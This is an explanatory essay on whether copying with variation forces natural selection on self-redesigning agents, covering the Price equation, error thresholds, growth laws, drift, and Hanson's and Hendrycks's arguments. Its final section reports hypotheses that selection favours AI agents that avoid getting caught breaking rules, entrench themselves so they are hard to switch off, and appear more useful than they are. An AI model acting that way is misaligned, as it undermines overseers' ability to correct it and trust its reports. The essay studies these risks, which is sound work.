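# Does copying with variation under limited resources force natural selection, even on agents that redesign themselves?

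## The claim and the terms it rests on

Natural selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs because some members leave more copies of themselves than others. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain plants and animals. People have since applied the idea to molecules, religions, business firms and computer programs, and some expect it to govern whatever comes after biology as well. The technologist Perry Metzger argued that trying to get rid of Darwinian evolution is "like trying to get rid of gravitation", and that there will be selection pressure given "limited resources and multiple competing actors capable of passing on characteristics". The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted this statement to dispute it in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007).

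Metzger's claim implies that even machines able to rewrite all of their own code would face the same selection pressure as bacteria. If the claim is wrong, some way of copying or redesigning must remove that pressure. Most of the argument depends on a few words that biologists use more strictly than other people do.

### The vocabulary

A *replicator* is anything with copies that tend to resemble it, whether or not it makes them itself. Bacteria and computer files are both replicators. Some writers reserve the word for things that pass on their structure faithfully. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, objects that selection requires no fixed standard of faithfulness, as long as parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. The looser definition includes awkward cases such as firms, whose offshoots resemble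 them only roughly.

A *lineage* is a replicator together with all its descendants, such as one bacterium and every cell that comes from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher David Hull treated lineages, rather than individual organisms, as the things that evolve.

*Heritable variation* means differences that carry over into the copies. If two versions of a program differ in one line, and all copies of each version keep that version's line, the difference is heritable. If one copy runs slowly because its computer is overheating, the slowness is also variation, but the next copy will not have it.

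*Fitness* is the expected number of copies a replicator leaves, usually compared with the population average. Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the example of an organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none, so its expected number is five. *Selection* is the shift in a population's make-up that follows from differences in fitness. If a population is half type A and half type B, and each A leaves twice as many copies as each B, then A makes up two thirds of the next generation.

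*Drift* is a shift that happens by chance, without a difference in fitness causing it. For example, two equally good versions of a program might sit on separate servers until a fire destroys one of the servers. Selection and drift can be hard to tell apart in practice, because lucky types and fit types both become more common. Godfrey-Smith proposes a causal test, under which a trait evolves by selection only if differences in that trait partly caused the differences in reproduction. By this test, a trait that is merely copied along with a useful one can spread through a whole population without itself being selected.

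*Cumulative selection* is selection repeated over many generations, so that one inherited improvement builds on another. The standard example is the eye, which no single mutation could have produced. Suppose a stretch of genetic material is one mutation short of everything an eye needs. While the material is rare, that last mutation has to occur in one of the few individuals that carry it. *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains that once selection has made the material common, the same mutation can occur in many more individuals. Selection therefore makes the next variant more likely to arise, though it does not create it.

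### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known short statement of what selection requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

1. The individuals in a population differ in their form, their physiology or their behaviour.
2. Individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too; in Lewontin's phrase, "fitness is heritable".

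While these conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin later loosened the last one, requiring only that the trait itself be heritable. Godfrey-Smith shows why with an example. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproductive success after that.

Lewontin deliberately stated the conditions without reference to any particular material. They describe correlations between a trait and success in reproducing, and between parent and offspring. Genes can produce the correlation between parent and offspring, but so can cultural teaching, and the population evolves either way. Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and cited an experiment on RNA molecules by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues. They mixed the chemical building blocks of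 RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture also contained a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If both types started in equal numbers and supplies lasted, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary type by about 40,000 to one within an hour. Without the interfering substance, both types doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, because a type's fitness always depends on its environment.

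Selection can act on programs on a server as it does on molecules in a tube. Versions of a program differ, people or other programs copy some versions more than others, and the copies keep the differences. Even the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks the fear of evolved AI is overblown, calls selection "perfectly substrate-neutral" in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

Metzger's version of the claim differs from Lewontin's in two ways. Metzger includes limited resources, while Lewontin says scarcity is "not integral to the argument". If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still gains share. Metzger also requires actors who can pass on characteristics, but never says that the actors must differ or that their differences must affect how many copies they leave. Perhaps Metzger thought this too obvious to mention, as it nearly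 always is for organisms. But it is the part of the claim most open to doubt for manufactured things, which can come off a production line identical.

### Three claims that travel together

People who call selection inevitable may mean that some types will become more common than others, that complex adaptations will build up, as eyes and brains did, or that whatever evolves will be selfish or dangerous to people. In the sentence about selection pressure, Metzger claims only that types will spread unequally. But Metzger also predicted that nature, "bloody in tooth and claw", would go on to a higher level, which sounds like a much stronger claim.

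Types can spread without anything complex building up. If two strains of bacteria share a flask and no new mutants appear, the process ends once the faster-growing strain takes over. *Evolution and Natural Selection* distinguishes between explaining why a type is common and explaining how it came to exist at all. A single round of selection can explain why a type is common. Selection helps explain how a type came to exist only when it runs in a loop, with each round's winners supplying the starting points for the next round of variation. The ancient poets Empedocles and Lucretius imagined a period at the beginning of the world when all sorts of creatures appeared and the monsters among them died off. Their story included variation and culling but no loop, so it could not account for new organs.

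Complex adaptation can also build up without a dangerous result. Many generations of breeding, for example, greatly changed dogs' bodies and temperaments, and mostly made them friendlier. Boudry, in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, offers domestication as a better model for AI than evolution in the wild. By contrast, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects natural selection to give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources, according to Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*. That conclusion requires a premise about which traits the environment favours, and no general account of copying and inheritance can supply one.

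Selection can be dangerous without producing anything complex. A reader commenting on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* described self-copying machines, each with a separate circuit that shuts copying off after a while. An error breaks the circuit in one machine, and its descendants inherit the fault and multiply without limit while all the others stop. This takes one step of selection and creates nothing new, since the mutant has only lost a part, but it could be a catastrophe. A proof that designed machines will never evolve anything intricate would therefore not show that they are safe.

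### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Self-modification* is an agent's deliberate change to its own design or to the design of its successors. Engineers have already built systems that do this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that begins with a single coding agent, a language model wrapped in a small program with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring so far, but it can pick any agent in the archive. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes a feature that it lacks, and writes it into its own code. The edited version runs as a new agent and is tested on the same kind of problems. If it works and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may become a parent in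 turn.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents could not change their underlying language model or the procedure for choosing parents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) catalogues later systems that develop the idea in different ways. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the record of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

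In the vocabulary above, these agents are replicators, the branches of the archive are lineages, and the edits are heritable variation. But the edits are very different from mutations. Harris points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) that mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an advanced AI might, in a single generation, design a successor that has little in common with it. Such an edit is *directed variation*, meaning variation made with a result in view.

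*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mathematical models of a population whose environment has just changed. In the Darwinian model, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population has to wait for the few individuals whose behaviour already suits the new environment to multiply. If they are rare enough, the wait can be arbitrarily long. In the Lamarckian model, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so the population doesn't depend on those few. In the agent-directed model, each individual also produces several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. If learning works well enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest.

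Self-modification could depart from Darwin more radically, by requiring no differences between individuals. Richard Levins and Lewontin drew this contrast in the 1980s in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*. They call Lamarck's theory "transformational" because in it a species changes when every member undergoes the same change, as when each giraffe stretches and all the necks get longer. Stars also evolve in this sense, since each passes through much the same life history. If a thousand identical AI agents all installed the same upgrade, the population would change without any type outbreeding another.

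Foresight alone does not exempt agents that redesign themselves from natural selection. A few definitions of natural selection require random variation, but Godfrey-Smith leaves the requirement out because selection can act on variation that is already biased towards useful changes. Selection may then explain less of the outcome, since the designer has produced part of it. Uniformity would exempt the agents for as long as it lasted, because Lewontin's conditions require differences. It is still unclear whether such agents would stay alike or make different choices, as the branches of the Darwin Gödel Machine do, and so give selection more variation to act on than mutation did.

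### The candidates and the three views

Four kinds of agent come up often in this debate. Nanodevices are hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves from digital instructions. Uploaded minds, also hypothetical, are human minds running as software. They appear in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, on whether unguided evolution would keep producing anything worth having. AI models already exist, and people copy them by the million. Firms, which have the longest record of the four, spin off other firms and imitate one another, though without much precision.

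Evidence about one kind of agent does not transfer easily to the others. A nanodevice might copy itself almost perfectly but be unable to redesign itself, while a firm reorganises all the time but copies itself badly. AI agents, and uploaded minds if they ever exist, could combine exact copying with deliberate redesign, which has no close precedent in biology.

There are three main views on whether natural selection would act on agents that redesign themselves. Metzger holds that selection is inescapable because wherever replicators differ and compete, the types that leave the most copies will prevail, however intelligent they are. Yudkowsky holds that designed replicators can stop it, because a designer can make copying so exact that almost no variation remains for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich hold that selection continues but people can steer it by deciding which variants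 get copied, as breeders did with dogs.

Whether people would keep deciding which variants multiply is a separate question. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" conditions, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, in which variants multiply according to their own success in an open environment.

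## What follows from copying, inheritance and scarcity

To calculate the effect of selection, we need to know only how many copies each type leaves and how closely those copies resemble their parents. The calculation is the same whether a breeder or an open environment determines which variants multiply.

Suppose a population contains two types of replicator, A and B. Each A leaves 1.1 copies a round on average, each B leaves one, and the parents then disappear. Type A starts as 1 per cent of the population. After each round, a random cull brings the total back to its original size without changing the two types' shares on average.

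If the population has 1,000 members, the first round turns 10 As and 990 Bs into 11 As and 990 Bs, raising A's share from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B, which starts at 1 to 99, by 1.1. A makes up only about 3 per cent of the population after twelve rounds, but half after about 48 and 99 per cent after about 96.

### The Price equation

Around 1970, George Price found a general formula for changes of this kind. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone.

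Let $z_i$ be the trait value of parent *i*. In the example, $z$ is 1 for an A and 0 for a B, so the average of $z$ is A's share. Let $q_i$ be the parent's share of the population, and let $w_i$ be its relative fitness, which is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population average. That average is 1.001 in the first round, so $w$ is about 1.099 for an A and 0.999 for a B. Relative fitness always averages 1 across the population.

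The copies of parent *i* make up a share $q_i w_i$ of the next generation. If their trait differs from their parent's by $\Delta z_i$ on average, the new population average is

$$\bar z' = \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i).$$

Subtracting the old average gives the change:

$$\Delta \bar z = \Big(\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i\Big) + \sum_i q_i w_i\, \Delta z_i.$$

The bracket contains the average of $w$ times $z$, minus the average of $z$. Since $w$ averages 1, this is the same as the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. Writing E for an average over the parents, the result is

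$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies than average. The *transmission term*, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, is the average difference between copies and their parents, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves.

When A copies itself perfectly, the transmission term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole gain of 0.001. If 5 per cent of A's copies come out as B, the copies average 0.95 instead of 1, and the transmission term cancels a little over half of the gain. If 10 per cent come out as B, the transmission term outweighs the covariance.

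| A's copies that turn into B | Selection term, first round | Transmission term, first round | Change in A's share | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.00099 | 0 | +0.00099 | 100% |
| 5% | +0.00099 | −0.00055 | +0.00044 | 45% |
| 10% | +0.00099 | −0.00110 | −0.00011 | 0% |

The selection term is the same in every row. With 10 per cent errors, selection still favours A, and A declines anyway.

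Weighting by fitness affects what counts as a copying error. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of sick individuals who would pass on their traits badly if they reproduced, but never do. An unweighted average would count their copying errors, although these cannot affect the next generation. The philosopher Samir Okasha still prefers an unweighted transmission term, because it puts every effect of fitness in the equation's other term. Godfrey-Smith replies that part of the change depends on fitness and inheritance jointly, and that any two-way split has to put that part in one term or the other.

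Gardner also rewrites the selection term as the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. A spreads slowly at first because, when it has 1 per cent of the population, almost everyone is a B and the variance is small. When the types are equally common, A gains about 24 times as much in a round as it did at the start. If a population has no variance, the selection term is zero, however large an advantage some absent type would have had.

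None of this predicts what a real population will do, because the equation is an identity that holds for any two collections whose members can be matched as parents and offspring. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team, which is correct but empty. Gardner answers that a child learning football does need to know this, and that the equation likewise defines what selection is. The equation also describes only one step. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that the average of a trait is not enough to calculate the round after next, which depends on the whole distribution. With only two types, A's share determines the distribution, so the calculation can be repeated for as long as the fitnesses stay at 1.1 and 1.0.

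The Price equation therefore can't show that selection is inescapable without a separate argument that the covariance will not be zero.

### When errors outrun selection

Whether A outcompetes B depends on how many of A's copies are still As. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, call this number the replacement rate, which is fitness multiplied by the fraction of faithful copies. A's fitness is 1.1, so with 5 per cent errors its replacement rate is 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, which is higher than B's 1.0. With 10 per cent errors, A's rate falls to 0.99, below B's. The two rates are equal when one in eleven of A's copies has an error, or about 9 per cent.

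Below the break-even error rate, A spreads but never makes up the whole population, because its copying errors keep producing Bs. With an error rate of 5 per cent, A settles at 45 per cent of the population, whether it starts at 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Above the break-even rate, A dies out, even if it starts at 100 per cent.

The chemist Manfred Eigen found this limit, the *error threshold*, in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have stored information. Suppose a molecule's advantage depends on a sequence of *L* symbols, all of which must be right, and copying gets each symbol wrong with probability $\mu$. A copy is faithful with probability $(1-\mu)^L$, which shrinks as the sequence grows. If the correct sequence leaves *r* times as many copies as its rivals, it persists only if

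$$r(1-\mu)^L > 1, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad L < \frac{\ln r}{\mu}.$$

With one error per thousand symbols, an advantage of 10 per cent can preserve a sequence of about 95 symbols, and a twofold advantage can preserve one of about 690. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest sustainable sequence ten times as long, while raising the advantage from twofold to tenfold makes it only about three times as long. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the error rate of copying without proofreading at between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, which limits molecules copied this way to between roughly a hundred and a thousand symbols.

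The sharpness of the threshold depends on what happens to the faulty copies. Bull and colleagues show that if some Bs mutate back into As, A never vanishes entirely, though when back mutation is rare the decline looks much the same. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, cites a proof that the threshold exists only where no mutant is lethal, but Bull and colleagues find one in a model where all of B's mutants die. In both accounts the better type loses to its own faulty copies, so at least some of those copies must be able to reproduce. If none of A's faulty copies could reproduce and no other type existed, A would have no competitor and would either sustain itself or go extinct.

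A type can also win by tolerating errors. Suppose a type C leaves only 1.05 copies a round, but its design tolerates errors so well that just 1 per cent of those copies lose their fitness. Its replacement rate would be about 1.04, so it would beat an A that loses 10 per cent of its copies. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because on a map where height stands for fitness, a broad low hill beats a narrow peak. Wilke describes simulations by Comas and colleagues in which this happened among self-copying programs in populations as small as 250. In 2005 Wilke knew of no clear demonstration in real viruses, but Harris cites experiments from 2007 that support the prediction.

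Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents to some degree. Eigen's result adds that the smaller a variant's advantage, the closer the resemblance must be for selection to maintain it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats this as a general balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission, which applies to any trait that copying tends to degrade.

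### Does fitness always rise?

If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Variance cannot be negative, so if there is no mutation and each type's fitness is constant, average fitness can only rise or stay the same. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the example, average fitness rises by 0.0001 in the first round and by 0.0024 in a round when the two types are equally common. It stops rising at 1.1, when only As remain.

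Mutation removes the guarantee that average fitness won't fall. Suppose a population starts with only As, whose fitness is 1.1, and 5 per cent of their copies turn into Bs, whose fitness is 1. Selection has no effect in the first round because there is no variance in fitness, so average fitness falls to 1.095. It keeps falling towards 1.045, the level at which selection removes Bs as fast as mutation creates them. *The Price Equation Program* reads Fisher's theorem as describing only the part of the change due to selection. On that reading, mutation does not refute the theorem, but the theorem no longer determines whether a population will get fitter. In Harris's model of self-designing AIs, average fitness can fall indefinitely unless further assumptions hold.

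### What scarcity adds

Lewontin's point that selection does not depend on scarcity holds here too. If we remove the cull from the example and let the population grow freely, after 48 rounds the original 10 As have become about 970, while the Bs, which only replace themselves, still number 990. A's share is just under half, exactly as it would be with the cull. Bull and colleagues assume a population that expands forever when they derive the error threshold, and say they do so only for convenience.

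When the cull caps the population at 1,000, about 505 Bs remain after 48 rounds, and nearly 500 places have passed from B to A. In the growing population, no B has lost anything. Scarcity turns a relative gain into displacement, and displacement is most of what people fear from selection, so Metzger was right to mention limited resources. Lewontin noted that Williams's axiomatic version of the theory did include limited population size, to give a more complete account of evolution.

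Scarcity produces displacement only if space keeps opening up. Suppose that copies never disappear, that each A makes 1.1 new copies per round and each B makes 1.0, and that there is space for a million copies. A population that starts with 10 As and 990 Bs fills the space in about ten rounds. By then A's share has risen from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent, and selection stops because there is no space for new copies. Bacteria die and release their resources, but a stored file remains until someone deletes it. Among programs, the rate of deletion may therefore matter as much as the shortage of space.

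### Three growth laws

So far A has kept an advantage of 10 per cent whether it was rare or common. This need not be so. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described the possibilities with one equation, which *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* takes as its starting point:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k x^q.$$

A replicator's growth per copy is $k x^{q-1}$, where *x* is its amount, *k* is its rate constant and the exponent *q* sets the growth law. When two replicators compete for a fixed total, the one with the higher growth per copy gains share.

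If *q* is 1, growth is exponential and each copy multiplies at the same rate no matter how many others there are. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) note in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* that this holds whenever copies replicate independently of each other. When types share a resource, the fastest excludes the rest, because every slower type is already shrinking by the time the shortage slows the fastest type's growth to zero.

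If *q* is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential and rare types have an advantage. Suppose *q* is one half, and *k* is 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B. When A has a 1 per cent share, it grows about eleven times as fast per copy as B. The advantage shrinks as A becomes common, and the two types balance when A has about 55 per cent. Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih showed in 1989 that replicators of this kind can all coexist, a result researchers have nicknamed the survival of everybody. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes it as a case in which Darwinian selection does not occur. That is too strong if selection means a change in shares, since A's share rises from 1 per cent to about 55, although neither type excludes the other.

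This law arises because a new strand of an RNA-like molecule sticks to the template that produced it, and separate strands of the same type also pair up when they meet. Paired strands cannot replicate, so as a type becomes more common, a larger share of it is unable to replicate. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, found that such growth helps different types coexist even when chance plays a part.

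Kovács and colleagues show that this coexistence has limits. Under the simple equation, growth per copy becomes infinite as a type becomes vanishingly rare, so no type could ever die out. When they modelled the pairing of strands directly, a rare type grew at a finite rate, and it could enter an established community only if that rate exceeded the community's turnover. Plentiful raw material usually made coexistence harder. The simulated communities were also vulnerable to a single type that grew exponentially because its free strands did not pair up. In a set of ten types, such a newcomer shut out the four whose growth rates when rare were lower than its own. Any increase in the total concentration then went entirely to the newcomer.

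If *q* is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential and whatever is already common wins. When *q* is 2 and A makes up 1 per cent of the population, B grows 90 times as fast per copy. Despite its better rate constant, A can win only if its share reaches about 48 per cent. The usual example is the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps to copy the next. According to *Hypercycle*, a review of the idea, a more efficient ring is very unlikely to replace one that has already won. The review suggests that this once-for-ever selection explains why life on Earth has a single genetic code.

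The number of digital copies mostly seems to grow exponentially, since one copy of a file does not usually interfere with making another. Messaging programs are an exception, because people install the one their friends already use, which favours the common program over the better one. People who claim that competition always promotes the fittest are assuming exponential growth, usually without saying so.

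### Chance

A better type can also disappear by chance. Most new types begin as a single copy. A lone A leaves 1.1 copies on average, but if the number follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent events usually do, it leaves none a third of the time in the first round alone.

J. B. S. Haldane calculated the chance of getting past this stage, as Bürger (2026) recounts in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*. A single mutant whose average number of offspring is 1 + *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of eventually taking over, if *s* is small. An advantage of 1 per cent therefore gives a 2 per cent chance of success, and 49 out of 50 such mutants vanish. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested this rule by introducing single mutants into a simulated population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs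 for each strength of selection. The results were close to 2*s* for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones. For A, with an advantage of 10 per cent, the rule gives 20 per cent, but the exact figure is nearer 18.

The risk falls quickly as the number of As grows. Ten As in a population of 1,000 have about one chance in seven of all dying out, while 10,000 As in a population of a million are practically safe. Repeated mutation also helps, since twelve separate appearances of A give about a 90 per cent chance that at least one takes hold. Drift can therefore delay a useful type for a long time, but it rarely excludes the type permanently if it keeps appearing.

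Haldane's rule also assumes that chance differences in the number of offspring are fairly small. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version for populations of constant size, in which an improvement's chance of taking over is 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. That variance is about 1 in the standard case. If users downloaded millions of copies of one version of a program and ignored thousands of other versions, the variance would be far higher and most small improvements would be lost.

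Chance also complicates the Price equation. If *w* counts the copies that parents actually left, the covariance includes luck. Gardner removes the luck by using expected numbers instead. Okasha proposes measuring drift as the gap between the actual and expected numbers. Godfrey-Smith objects that a population can match the expected numbers by chance, so the size of the gap cannot show what caused the result. His causal test depends on whether the trait made a difference, and the equation does not contain that information.

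### Where the short lists fail

Godfrey-Smith collected cases in which a population has variation, heredity and differences in fitness but does not change. These are Lewontin's three conditions, which, like the similar lists in textbooks, appear to be sufficient for change.

One example comes from the philosopher Robert Brandon and concerns wealth. Twelve people fall into three equal groups, with wealth of 2, 1.67 and 1.33. The richer ones tend to have more children, and rich parents tend to have rich children, but some children end up one step poorer than their parents. With suitable numbers, the next generation again has four people in each group. Wealth varies, affects reproduction and is strongly heritable, yet its distribution stays the same. In the Price equation, a transmission term of −0.11 cancels a selection term of +0.11. A's equilibrium at 45 per cent is another such case.

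A population can also stay the same without a general downward drift in inheritance. Take three short individuals, with a height of 1, and three tall ones, with a height of 2. Each short individual has one short child, and two of the tall ones have one tall child each. The third tall individual has four tall children and three short ones. Tall individuals have more children on average, and taller children on average, but half of the next generation is still short and half tall, because the tall parent with the large family also has short children. Godfrey-Smith's remedy is to weight heritability by fitness, so that parents with more offspring count for more in measuring how well the trait passes on.

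Selection can also keep a population from changing. Suppose individuals of medium height reproduce most, but some of their offspring are short or tall. Short and tall individuals leave fewer offspring, but more of them are born each generation, so the average height stays the same even though fitness continues to differ between individuals.

Counting offspring can also mislead when types reproduce at different speeds. Suppose every individual splits into two, but one type does so every day and the other every two days. Each individual leaves two offspring, so a simple count shows no difference in fitness, yet the first type doubles daily while the second grows by about 41 per cent a day. The fixed rounds in the example of A and B hide this problem. For real replicators, fitness has to include speed, which is likely to matter a great deal for software that can copy itself in seconds.

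Okasha went further in response to such cases and proposed a single condition, that a parent's fitness should correlate with the average trait of its offspring. Godfrey-Smith answers with a population in which all the parents are the same height. If the parents with more children happen to have taller children, Okasha's condition holds, but the parents' heights cannot explain the correlation, because they did not differ. The correlation is either an accident or the result of selection on some other trait.

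Godfrey-Smith concludes that the short lists try to do two jobs at once. A definition of natural selection that covers every case will not predict change, and a recipe that does predict change will have to leave some cases out. The recipe that survives applies to populations that reproduce in distinct rounds. A trait will evolve by natural selection if:

1. members of the population differ in the trait;
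2. the trait covaries with the number of offspring they leave, partly because the trait itself makes a difference to that number;
3. offspring inherit the differences, with no bias in one direction.

If transmission is biased against the trait, the trait still becomes more common as long as the selection term is larger than the opposing transmission term. In a small population, this holds only on average because of drift.

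The recipe for natural selection does not include scarcity, and copying alone does not satisfy it. The recipe also covers only one round. For selection to continue, the next round needs heritable differences that affect copying, and the mathematics does not include a source for them.

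## The view that no population of replicators escapes selection

People who consider selection inescapable argue that heritable differences will always arise in a large population, and that one lineage copying itself faster than the rest is enough to restart selection. The economist Robin Hanson defended this position on a futurist mailing list after Robert Bradbury proposed that advanced life would naturally come to prefer staying invisible to spreading. Hanson (2003) replied that, without unified control over the universe, "there is simply no such thing as taking over evolution" in the long run. He argued that the preferences that produced the most descendants would win, regardless of their other consequences.

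Nick Bostrom calls that kind of unified control a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority that no rival can challenge. Hanson treats a singleton as the only way to escape selection. Others who share the view think even a singleton would evolve from within.

### Hanson's colonists

Hanson had already worked out the argument for colonists spreading between the stars in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which Metzger commented on. In his model, each colony grows at its star for a while and then launches seeds, craft that can found colonies at other stars. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first keeps it.

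Suppose 99 of the first 100 colonies decide to spend ten years at every new star building monuments. Apart from that, every colony develops its star for 100 years, then sends seeds ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes another 100 years. The monument builders advance ten light years every 210 years, and the other colony's descendants advance ten every 200. After a million years those descendants are 50,000 light years out, about 2,400 light years ahead of the monument builders. Everyone at the frontier descends from the one colony in 100 that chose not to build monuments.

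The winners are not simply the colonists who put the most into launching seeds as soon as they can. A colony that leaves too early has few resources and can launch only a few seeds, most of which will fail on the way. In Hanson's model, the colonists who hold the frontier are those who solve

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{N}{A} \ge 1,$$

where *x* is the distance from one colony to the next, *T* is the time from one landing to the next, *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* is the number that must set out for one to arrive. If *N*/*A* is below 1, the lineage dies out. If it is above 1, the lineage has seeds to spare, and any descendants that leave slightly earlier or fly slightly farther will pull ahead. The frontier therefore settles at the point where, on average, exactly one of a colony's seeds survives. When every light year of travel carries the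 same risk, frontier colonists also wait to launch until growth at their star has begun to slow. Selection at the frontier rewards that much patience, but it doesn't reward monuments.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes the resulting way of life without the equations. Colonists at the leading edge devote few resources to luxuries, because those resources could instead speed up their growth or travel. Even if nearly everyone began with gentler aims, one or two colonists determined to win the race whatever it took could be enough to produce this outcome, given enough generations.

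If colonists differ in strategy and pass their strategies on, it follows mathematically that the faster lineages take the frontier. Real colonists might not meet those conditions. Hanson says there must be enough stability of personality from one generation to the next, enough generations and enough variation. He gave a chance of at least 5 per cent that the whole set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. People cite his argument as proof of inevitability, which is a stronger claim.

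The number of generations depends on how far a seed can fly. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, contrasts Hanson's short hops with settlement over very long distances, which involves few generations and so might favour different strategies. In the example above, the leading lineage goes through 5,000 generations in a million years. If its seeds could fly 10,000 light years at a time, it would cover the same distance in five generations. Selection could still sort the colonists who set out, but it would have few generations in which to build on the results.

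Selection could also fail for lack of variation. Hanson imagines a strong central government that lasts a million years, under which every colonist works to prevent unusual personalities in neighbours, descendants and "future selves". Such a government would have to be in place early, while the economy near Earth is still growing quickly and richer, more advanced expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows, nobody can catch colonists with a long lead.

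Selection may also leave the losers outnumbered but still present. In Hanson's essay *The Great Filter*, colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". But Hanson assumes that defending a developed star takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so the first settlers can hold on to it indefinitely. Most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, and its character depends on who stayed when the wave passed. Competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving people behind, so Hanson expects the habits of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary. On this account, selection could determine who leads the expansion and still leave most of the settled universe to people with other priorities.

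### Hendrycks on competing AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the same reasoning to a much nearer future, arguing that AI agents will meet each of Lewontin's three conditions.

The agents will vary because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to different purposes. A mixed population also tends to make better decisions than a uniform one and is less likely to share a fatal weakness. Designs will persist because developers build on earlier versions, and because agents can imitate other agents or design new ones. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses architectures and data that worked before. Some designs will spread more than others because people prefer agents that are cheaper or more accurate. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as newer browsers improved,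 and Microsoft then built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even through a competitor's product.

Hendrycks concludes that evolution by natural selection is assured, which leaves "only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity". The pressure will be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if companies and countries compete hard.

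The argument's weak point is inheritance. Hendrycks counts inheritance as present if each generation resembles the last in any way. But a favoured trait can still become rarer if too many copies lose it, as type A did. Developers who train each new model to be honest are trying to make deception rarer in this way. In an appendix, Hendrycks quotes Godfrey-Smith's stricter recipe, which requires that inheritance not be biased in one direction, but the accompanying examples of AI development do not address such bias.

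Hendrycks also expects selection to favor selfish traits, meaning traits that increase the spread of an agent's own information, often at others' expense and whether or not the agent intends this. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better. An AI system that is deeply embedded in a company's daily work is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An agent can also gain users by appearing more useful than it is, because people reward answers they believe are correct.

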